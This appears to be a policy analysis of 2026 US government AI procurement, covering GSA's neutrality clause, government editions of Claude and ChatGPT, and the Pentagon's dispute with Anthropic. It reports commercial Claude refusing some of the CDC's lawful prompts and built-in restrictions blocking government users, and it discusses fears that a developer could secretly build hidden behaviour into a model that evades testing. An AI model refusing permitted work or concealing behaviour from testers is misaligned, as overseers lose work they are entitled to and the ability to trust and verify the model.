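The rules on data had a similar effect. Contractors could not use government data to train or improve models for other customers, and GSA classed its own benchmarks as government data. A vendor that failed GSA's bias test therefore could not train its commercial model on the test questions. It could still write its own questions, and learn from the result if GSA chose to share it.

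The government's exclusive ownership of custom work might also have encouraged some companies to change their public models. The definition of custom work excluded anything a company developed independently, without using the government's confidential information or design specifications. A developer that expected to face a bias test could therefore retrain its general model before bidding, keep the rights to the work and sell the same model to everybody. If it did the same work under the contract, it would own none of it. Retraining early would make business sense for any change that did not put off public customers.

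### Objections and the June revision

In their April letter, the four civil liberties groups described the clause as part of a wider effort to use federal purchasing to pressure AI companies into serving the administration's political goals. They argued that GSA had not explained what it meant by "historical accuracy" or "objectivity", and that ideological neutrality cannot be technically defined or measured. They also objected that GSA asked for neutrality while naming DEI as a viewpoint to disfavour. They warned that the clause would produce "the worst of both worlds", with some vendors removing safeguards and more responsible ones refusing to sell to the government.

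The objection about measurement is a little too strong, because testers can compare a model's answers to matched political questions, as Vought's memo describes. But someone has to decide which questions count as political and what an even-handed answer looks like, and under the March draft officials could have decided this in private. The groups also exaggerated when they wrote that the draft would make the order's objectives a standard part of every federal contract. It covered only GSA solicitations and contracts for AI.

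Other advocates, a coalition of civil rights organisations, said in *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) that they hoped to "strengthen and expand" the proposed rules. The spillover argument would apply equally to conditions these groups might prefer. If GSA required tests for discriminatory answers and a developer fixed its shared model to pass them, public users would get the fixed model too.

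GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 17 June, invited comments on a second draft of the clause until 3 August. GSA had removed the first draft's ban on refusals and its licence for any lawful purpose, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), a notice from the law firm Jenner & Block. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the new licence covered only what the contract's purposes required and, as a rule, only the model's "commercially available features". Under those terms an agency would normally get the product the company already sold, including its usual refusals.

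Pullin and colleagues found the June draft stricter only in its neutrality terms. GSA deleted "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" compliance and could no longer excuse a biased model by pointing to the developer's ordinary commercial practices. GSA also dropped its reference to DEI and prohibited manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas" in general. This answered the complaint that GSA had singled out one viewpoint, but left officials to decide which other views were dogmas.

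The June draft also listed ways a contractor might introduce an ideological judgment. Venable quotes the list, which includes "training data selection, fine-tuning", system prompts and the reference documents a model retrieves before it answers. A company selects most of its training data before it has a government edition and can hardly reverse that selection for one customer, so the June text came closer than the others to a condition on the shared model. But the ban covered only intentional judgments that appeared in Data Outputs. A developer with slanted training data could still have offered the government a separate version that did not show the slant, if it could build one.

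In many cases, it was doubtful that such a condition would reach the developer. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements had to pass down the whole supply chain, including to developers who were not party to the main contract. Pullin and colleagues pointed out that some of these companies might not know they were supporting a federal contract. BSA, a software trade association, told GSA that implementing the principles was infeasible, and that firms that only provide a service using someone else's model would probably be unable to comply with the clause.

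A reseller in that position can ask the developer for help, find another model or give up the contract. A developer might eventually change its product if many resellers ask for the same thing, but one that sells directly to agencies has far more reason to make the change because its own contract is at risk.

Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others also had major problems with the June draft, including with the Unbiased AI Principles, according to FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. The draft did give vendors some new protection against abrupt penalties. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the government would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause. A vendor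 could use that time to adjust the agency's settings.

The civil liberties groups commented on the neutrality terms again in August, with the digital equity group Upturn in place of Protect Democracy. EPIC (2026) credited GSA with substantial improvements, including dropping the requirement that systems produce outputs for all lawful purposes, but asked it to delete the Unbiased AI Principles entirely. The groups warned that the clause "could pressure developers to modify their models" to suit a particular administration's objectives, because the principles were undefined and the government would use its own benchmarks. This was essentially the spillover argument, although the groups did not say whether developers would confine such changes to government customers. EPIC's account of the comments gives no example of a developer that had already made such a change.

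### The final text

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and changed the clause considerably. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments had mostly disappeared. The contractor must now use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure the LLM" so that it answers factual questions, puts accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

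Two of those three verbs refer to work that developers normally do for all their customers. The EPA employee and the student share the model that a company designs and trains, and only the configuration is easy to vary between them. On its own, the sentence could therefore have wide effects. But almost every developer would say it already trains its models to be accurate, and a vendor that tries sensibly and falls short has still made "reasonable efforts." A company that documents its existing accuracy work has a good argument that it does not need to change anything.

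If the clause did lead to retraining, few people would object to more accurate answers on factual questions. "Objectivity" is harder to apply when the EPA employee asks whether the government should limit emissions from power plants. One official might want the arguments on each side, while another might regard any mention of climate damage as slanted. The final text removes the explicit instruction to avoid ideological dogmas, but officials could still disagree about what an objective answer to a political question is.

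GSA kept its right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase it did not explain. If the EPA employee asked for a list of the largest power plants in a state, and the model added that poorer neighbourhoods are more exposed to their pollution, some officials would see a relevant fact and others an unrequested political point. The clause no longer forbids the remark, but an agency could still record it as a fault and stop using the model.

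GSA also appears to accept compliance through a model's settings. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley, some of the clause's requirements may depend on how a model is configured and deployed. In those cases the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and technical capability. A vendor could reasonably respond to a complaint by showing the agency how to write a better system prompt, without changing the model's weights.

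GSA's June draft exempted AI built into common commercial products such as word processors. The final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools that have a language model as a material feature, if the government is buying that feature and using it to process government data. Businesses and private customers also use many of these tools.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing regulation that applies to a whole class of contracts. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, set out how these deviations work in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026). Contracting officers may use new language immediately and must use it from its effective date, which for this clause is 19 October. They may add it to an existing contract only with "appropriate consideration", meaning that the vendor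 gets something in return. The deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation.

Under these rules, the clause can apply to vendors at different times, which matters when dating its effects. A model that changed in early October might have been covered by a contract with the new language, while another vendor could continue for months under an older contract without it. GSA scheduled Refresh 34, the update that would add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, for 6 November. A formal rulemaking with another public comment period is to follow, but GSA had not announced dates for it when it issued the clause.

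### Notice, suspension and costs

Under the final text, a contractor has seven calendar days to notify the government of a change that materially increases output bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. This gives officials less influence over a shared model than the Energy Department's clause, which requires notice before certain changes take effect. The company may already have released the new model to the public by the time GSA's customers hear of a problem.

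The duty also covers only changes that increase bias. A vendor that removes what officials regard as a left-wing slant does not see itself as increasing bias, so it has nothing to report. Outsiders looking for evidence of spillover would be most interested in that kind of change. The notices that vendors do send may also be hard to obtain, because the March draft required the government to keep contractors' confidential documentation private unless the law demanded disclosure.

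The March draft also required contractors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies evaluate a new model alongside the old one before withdrawing the old one, for 30 days after a major update and 15 days after a minor one. During that period, the EPA employee might still have been using a model that the student no longer had, and anyone comparing their answers could easily have mistaken a delayed update for a separate government version.

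The final text broadened the right to suspend use. Both drafts let GSA suspend a system until the vendor had satisfactorily addressed performance issues, which implied that some issue existed. The final clause allows suspension "at any time", so an agency can stop using a model whose answers it dislikes without first showing that the vendor broke a term. A suspension affects only the government's own use, but a vendor that depends heavily on agency sales might soften its model's answers to avoid one.

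GSA also limited the contractor's financial risk. If an agency terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected task or delivery order. On a $2 million order, the cap is $500,000. If the clause applied to an order at xAI's 2025 price of 42 cents per agency, the cap would be about ten cents. The cap therefore weakens one motive for retraining a shared model, but not the main one, because in most cases a developer would worry much more about losing future sales than about paying to remove its model.

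### Reactions in October

Several of the earlier critics welcomed the final text. The title of Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes the procurement scholar Tillipman on the removal of most of the neutrality language. Tillipman thought the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was, but noted that GSA's options were limited while the executive order remained in force.

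CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries expected the "really scaled-back version" to have significantly fewer harmful effects. He still saw "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor, because an administration with a political agenda could interpret accuracy and objectivity broadly. Corynne McSherry, the EFF's legal director, agreed that the government should test models for bias and said it was moving in the right direction. She worried that officials could apply the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" to material they disliked and then refuse to work with the company behind it.

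Will also reported that contractors must still hand over documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though GSA deleted the list of principles from the clause. A vendor would presumably have to look up the order or Vought's memo to learn what the documents should cover. The drafting is awkward, but a duty to describe existing tests is much easier to meet without changing a model than June's duty to ensure neutrality.

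Companies and advocacy groups could comment on two drafts of the clause, and GSA removed much of what they opposed. This partly addresses the objection that purchasing conditions avoid public debate, although Congress did not vote on the clause and GSA may revise it again in the formal rulemaking. Agencies that order through GSA must still follow the executive order, so they may need to add their own neutrality terms to comply.

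### The Pentagon's templates

On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause became mandatory, the Pentagon issued guidance based on the principles that GSA had largely cut. John Tenaglia, the official in charge of the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent the guidance in a memo to the military departments, several commands and other defense agencies. He wrote that they had to comply with the White House's directives but could adapt the contract language to the context and risk of each purchase.

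Harper describes three attachments. The office requesting the model uses the first to record which transparency requirements suit the purchase. The second contains standard wording for solicitations, listing the documents vendors must submit to show compliance. The third provides contract language for the statement of work, where the buyer specifies what the vendor must deliver.

Much of this concerns disclosure. The Pentagon must obtain enough information to determine whether a model complies with the order, and according to one attachment, companies closer to the original developer can generally provide more. A reseller that knows little about how a model was trained may therefore be able to submit less than the developer could. Tenaglia also wrote that the templates would help staff "enforce" the principles, so a Pentagon component could go beyond disclosure and write a duty about the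 model's answers into the contract.

The effect on public users is harder to predict because each component can adapt the wording. If every component copied a strict version, a developer might meet it in the shared model. If the Army and the Navy asked for different things, one set of weights could not easily satisfy both, so the developer would have more reason to handle each request through that customer's own prompts and filters.

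## Government editions, separate models and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The spillover argument assumes that agencies and the public use the same model. Published product guides largely support this assumption for the chatbots that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to civilian agencies. For classified work, however, Anthropic has supplied national security agencies with separate models since 2025. The Pentagon was using those models when its dispute with the company began in early 2026, yet the dispute still threatened the rest of Anthropic's business.

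### What civilian agencies get

Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government* says that new models typically reach Claude for Government, the company's edition for agencies, within two days of their commercial release, and often on the same day. The timing depends on when a model is available on Vertex AI, the Google cloud service that runs the models for this edition. Anthropic then finishes the setup, and the model appears in agency staff's menus without a request.

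One or two days is far too short to train and test a separate version. If the EPA employee used Claude for Government and picked the same model as the student, they would almost certainly be using the same weights. Anthropic could train a government variant alongside each public model and release the two together, but its guide mentions no such variant.

The servers do differ, as Vertex AI keeps the traffic inside an environment with a "High" authorisation from FedRAMP, the programme that approves the security of cloud services for federal use. The authorisation covers the infrastructure, so a new model does not need its own audit, and officials get no chance through FedRAMP to object to its answers before staff start using it. An agency that wants advance notice, or wants to opt in to each model, has to arrange that with Anthropic. The Energy Department's clause requires notice of certain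 changes, so a department using it would probably need such an arrangement.

Agency staff may also have fewer models to choose from. "Lite" seats, the default in Anthropic's offer to federal agencies, include the Sonnet and Haiku models but not Opus, which the company recommends for complex work. If an EPA employee with a Lite seat and a member of the public using Opus asked the same question about power plants, their answers could differ for non-political reasons. Anyone comparing the two editions has to use the same model in both.

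OpenAI sells agencies FedRAMP versions of its API and of ChatGPT Enterprise, its chatbot for organisations. OpenAI says in *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* that it strives "to be as close to Commercial parity as possible". Agencies get all the flagship GPT models on the commercial API, but not the specialised models for images, speech or life science. Their API requests go to a separate government address. OpenAI does not train on their data, which is also its policy for ordinary Enterprise customers.

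The government version of ChatGPT searches pages that OpenAI has already indexed and stored, not the live web. If the EPA changed an emissions rule on Monday, its own employee might get an answer on Tuesday based on the old rule, while the student's ChatGPT found the new one, even if the two models had identical weights. Someone testing for spillover could easily mistake this difference in search for a difference between the models.

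When OpenAI (2026) announced its FedRAMP authorisation in April, it promised to keep narrowing the gap between its government and commercial products. It said agencies could now use its most powerful models, including GPT-5.5, and that public servants "should not have to wait" for capabilities already available to the rest of the economy. A company that sells its government edition on these terms has a reason to avoid maintaining a separate government model, since it would have to retrain and retest that model for every release while agencies waited.

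Google's and xAI's arrangements are much less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Civilian agencies can also buy Grok under xAI's 42-cent agreement. Neither the contract awards nor the price shows which weights an agency receives, so we can only guess whether Google and xAI supply models the way Anthropic and OpenAI do.

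Software built on the Claude API uses a separate system prompt from the one in Anthropic's public app. It is unclear whether the government chat editions use their companies' public prompts, because neither company's guide mentions system prompts. Claude for Government might use the public prompt, an edited copy or something else. If Anthropic deleted an instruction from that edition's prompt because the EPA objected to it, the answers the student gets would change only if the public app used the same text.

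### The CDC's refused prompts

At least one civilian agency has used the same model as the public. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using Anthropic's general commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the episode in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

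Lin does not explain what Anthropic changed. The commercial version has safeguards that detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene, and Anthropic may simply have relaxed them for one customer. It had good reason not to do so for everybody, because a question about a dangerous pathogen is more worrying from an anonymous user than from a public health agency. Nothing in the order suggests that public users received a less restricted model.

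This supports the reply that settings are often enough. A government customer complained about a shared model's behaviour, and the developer apparently solved the problem for that customer. But an exception to a refusal is one of the easier changes to limit to one customer. If the CDC had complained that the model's answers on vaccine policy were slanted, the developer might have had no single safeguard to relax.

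### Claude Gov

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, "a custom set" of models built exclusively for US national security customers. Only people who work in classified environments can use them. Claude for Government is a different product, though the names are easy to confuse. Lin's order uses the name "Claude Gov" for an August 2025 agreement with GSA that covered all three branches of government, a far wider group than the customers described in Anthropic's announcement.

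The most relevant change for the spillover argument is that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". An ordinary model might decline to summarise a document marked secret, which is sensible with the public but unhelpful to an analyst whose job is to read such documents. Anthropic also reported that the models better understand intelligence and defence material, languages and dialects that matter to national security, and complex cybersecurity data. A system prompt would be unlikely to produce all of these changes, so Anthropic probably changed the weights. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether it started from a public model or how much extra training it did.

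The safeguards around the model also differ. Lin describes a limited monitor on Claude Gov that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block a prompt or alter the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that attack without human control.

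| | Claude for Government | OpenAI's FedRAMP edition | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Commercial models, up to about two days after release | All flagship commercial GPT models | Custom models |
| Where they run | Google's FedRAMP High environment | OpenAI's separate government service | Classified environments |
| Main differences for users | No Opus models with default seats | No live web search; some features and specialised models missing | Fewer refusals on classified material; different monitoring and usage policy |
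| System prompt | Not covered in the company's guide | Not covered in the company's guide | Not covered in the announcement |

Claude Gov is the main counterexample to the third step of the spillover argument, that a company will change its shared model because maintaining separate models costs more. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov models since March 2025. Anthropic made these models refuse less often without having to change the public version of Claude.

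Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to offer national security agencies a separate model, though. These agencies are valuable customers, as the $200 million ceiling on the July 2025 agreement suggests. They need abilities the public has little use for, and Anthropic would not want to give everyone a model with weaker safeguards. None of these reasons applies to a neutrality condition. It covers agencies that may pay very little for each user, and a company could reason that the public would also welcome more balanced answers. Claude Gov therefore shows that a developer can maintain a separate version, but it is weaker evidence that a developer would do so to change how its model treats emissions limits.

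### The terms the Pentagon demanded

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Lin recounts that the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. GSA's March draft contained a similar term.

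Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point in emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a ban on unlawful uses would permit too much. It also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Anthropic did not suit its needs.

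Hegseth met the company's representatives on 24 February. By an undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

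Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

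Civilian agencies complied quickly. The Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were among those that barred or cut off Claude, and GSA removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. Civil servants who had no part in the two disputed military and surveillance uses therefore lost access to Claude.

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. It rested mainly on a four-page memo in which Michael cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during fighting. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

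### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws, section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under the 2018 act. So on 9 March Anthropic challenged the use of section 3252 in Lin's court in California and the use of the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit.

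Lin temporarily blocked the directives and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. In response, the administration removed the label and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon secures AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to MeriTalk, the result was that Anthropic could not get Defense Department contracts but could continue to work with other agencies.

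Both courts later reached final decisions. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She pointed to the language of the two social media posts and to Michael's complaints about the press. She thought his email about a nearly finished deal made little sense if he believed the company was a threat.

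On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the 2018 law more broadly. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

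The two rulings conflict only in part. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and Lin was also judging Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which went much further than the designation. But the judges disagreed about the government's motive, though they considered much the same events. Lin thought the government was making a public example of a critic, while Katsas thought it was reacting as a buyer to a supplier that would not accept its terms.

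Neither court ordered the Pentagon to drop its "all lawful uses" demand. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her orders allowed it to end its contracts by lawful means. An agency can therefore insist on such a term and buy from another vendor if the first one refuses. The courts disagreed about how much more an agency can do to a vendor that refuses.

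The exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force during the appeals. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thought the full court would probably take it, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

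### Whether a separate version could have met the demand

The Pentagon already had a separate version of Claude. It wanted Anthropic to delete two prohibitions from a contract, which extra training could not do. Lin described the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. If Anthropic had signed on 27 February, it could have delivered the same weights the next day, and the student's Claude would not have changed.

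That account may be slightly too simple, because a model can also refuse a lawful task on its own. The D.C. Circuit observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The CDC's trouble was with the commercial model. But if Claude Gov had also learned in training to refuse some lawful military task, such as choosing targets, the Pentagon might have needed new weights as well as a new contract. Anthropic could still have made that change in Claude Gov alone.

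The Pentagon said it did not trust Anthropic to train the model, which is a harder problem for the reply that a company can build a separate version for the government. Lawfare summarised the government's case as a fear that Anthropic would build "undisclosed guardrails" into the product to carry out its private view of morality. In a court filing, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivery, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin read this as conceding that signing would not have protected Anthropic. By the same logic, a separate version would not have protected it either, because Anthropic would have trained that version too.

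Testing is the usual way to address this kind of distrust. Lin found it undisputed that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work. Once installed, the model is static, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The company can only supply a replacement, which goes through the same tests. By the time of the final ruling, the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic might interfere with a model during an operation.

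This did not satisfy Katsas's majority, which reasoned that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it would need new versions, and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each of them. That is true, but the Pentagon would also test each new version and decide whether to install it. The majority's argument therefore depends on whether a determined developer could hide something from those tests. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. If the Pentagon took the worry seriously, it would have the same reason to fear hidden judgments in another company's model.

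Under the Unbiased AI Principles, a company accused of ideological bias could offer a government version that passed every test, and an official might still suspect that the people who trained the public model had hidden the same views in the government one. The company might then change its public model as well, to show good faith. Nothing in Lin's order indicates that Anthropic did this or that the Pentagon asked for it.

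### A penalty on the whole company

A separate version limits how far a change to a model can spread, but not what a dissatisfied buyer can do to the company. If the Pentagon had only ended its contract, Anthropic would have lost that contract's revenue. As written, Hegseth's directive also forced every military supplier to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, including suppliers that used Claude only for non-military work. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the directive, but Hegseth still had not withdrawn it when Lin ruled in August.

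Anthropic told the court that if the measures stood, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related Pentagon clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from Anthropic's own declarations, but they show that its government sales alone are a poor measure of what it stood to lose.

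When deciding whether to build a separate government version, a developer normally compares the cost of maintaining a second model with the value of the government's business. A penalty this large changes that calculation. If refusing one buyer's terms could also lose the developer a large part of its commercial business, it might accept terms that the contract alone would never justify. That loss could be billions, far more than the decommissioning costs in GSA's clause. The developer might also try to avoid trouble with the government in areas no contract covers, including its public model's answers.

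Lin thought the government intended its treatment of Anthropic as a lesson for other companies. She wrote that a public example works by deterring third parties, in this case presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Trump's use of the word "woke" also suggested that a company's supposed politics could count against it in a dispute about weapons and surveillance.

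But deterrence doesn't necessarily change the model the public uses. The trade associations that supported Anthropic in Lin's court said their members might have to "reengineer their government offerings" because of the episode. That would change the government edition, where sceptics of spillover expect changes to stay. Companies might also say less in public, accept looser usage terms or leave the defence market, none of which would change what the student reads about emissions limits.

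Anthropic's response is evidence that a threat on this scale does not always work. The company kept its two restrictions and sued. The government cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but Lin gave these little weight because her injunction was already in force. Officials continued to discuss Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company, and according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy it. A developer has some power to refuse if the government badly wants its product, but a smaller company without such a product might not last until the first court hearing.

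Joel Thayer defended the Pentagon in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier, a switch Anthropic had offered to make easy, but a much weaker one for banning unrelated commercial dealings.

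The surviving exclusion, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, is narrower than Hegseth's original directive but can still affect more than one product. Katsas's majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid an inquiry into each contractor's uses. A separate version of a model helps only if the buyer is willing to distinguish between uses, and the court did not require the Pentagon to do so. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggested contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that did so would also take Claude away from staff who had never worked on a military project.

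### Contract terms and direct orders

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could refuse a contract term and accept the consequences, but the threatened order was meant to remove that choice. An export-control order suspending general access to a model would also restrict supply directly, so the public would lose the model whether or not any agency had bought it or the company kept a separate version for government use. Such an order could affect public users far more than a procurement condition does, but the effect would not be spillover from government purchasing.

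## What a government-only version costs

Claude Gov shows that a developer can keep a separate model for government customers. But if an agency asked for more neutral answers on emissions limits, the developer would want to know what a second model costs and whether a cheaper option would work. In 2026, industry groups told GSA that its AI clause would push vendors to make government-only products. They attributed this to many parts of the clause, and seldom mainly to political neutrality.

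### The industry's warnings

In its *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a response to the March draft, the trade group TechNet expected contractors to have to maintain a "parallel, government-only product" alongside their commercial one. This would turn a catalogue purchase into a custom order. TechNet attributed the extra cost mainly to the terms on data and intellectual property. It said vendors could not reuse work they had done for the government, so they would need "entirely separate systems and methodologies" for government work.

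TechNet also objected to the neutrality terms, calling them subjective standards backed by secret tests, but it did not single them out as a reason to build a second model.

MeriTalk's *GSA’s proposed AI contract policy faces resistance from tech sector* reports that another trade group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, used almost the same sentence about a parallel product. The group's members include Amazon Web Services, Google and Palantir. The two letters are worded so similarly that they probably count as one argument about cost, not two independent judgments.

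The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warned of "federal-only product forks" in *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. These are separate versions that a company develops for the government. The foundation predicted that they would lead to fewer suppliers, slower updates and higher prices, and pointed out that FedRAMP had already moved away from federal-only products after years of delay. It thought GSA was trying to solve too many problems with one set of terms, and wanted the agency placing each order to decide most of the requirements.

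The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, said that if the government owned the improvements a company made during a contract, as the June draft proposed, the company might build bespoke versions "that are not updated as frequently" to protect its rights in the commercial product. The alliance also objected to giving 30 days' notice of material changes. Vendors update commercial AI services continuously, so it argued that this rule would in effect require a government-specific version. In its comments on the Unbiased AI Principles, the alliance criticized the undisclosed tests and the decommissioning costs but did not predict a separate model.

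The US Chamber of Commerce gave neutrality even less attention in its letter. Writing for the Chamber, Richards (2026) warned in *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* that agencies would end up with "Government-unique AI solutions", and blamed record-keeping, data segregation, documentation and audits. He asked for objective criteria for the ban on "ideological dogmas" in one short item near the end. The Coalition for Government Procurement emphasised bookkeeping in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), saying that contractors would need strict version control and separate accounts to show which improvements public money had paid for.

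Most of these groups represent companies that wanted lighter terms, and sellers often ask for such terms by predicting higher prices. Neither TechNet nor Richards estimated what a second product would cost. Their letters are good evidence that vendors dislike running two products, but they provide little evidence about the cost of a model that differs from the public one only in how it handles political questions.

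The warnings in the letters also support the spillover argument only indirectly. If the clause forced a company to build a parallel product, the EPA employee would use that product and the student's model would not change. But a vendor that badly wants to avoid a second product may prefer to change its existing one.

### What a second model involves

To satisfy a neutrality clause, a developer would adjust a model it had already trained, using post-training, and avoid repeating the general stage of training if it could. For the question about power plants, staff would collect sample answers, have people or other models judge which are more balanced, and train the model towards those. This takes little computing by a large developer's standards. Deciding what counts as a balanced answer on emissions limits may take longer, especially if the agency has not said.

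The developer then has to test whether the new answers would satisfy the agency and whether the model has become worse at anything else. A model trained to present both sides of the argument over emissions limits might also start to hedge about how much carbon dioxide a plant emits, which would breach the truth-seeking principle. Secret government tests make this harder. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology firms, told GSA that companies would be maintaining models without any way to tell whether the models were performing as the government expected.

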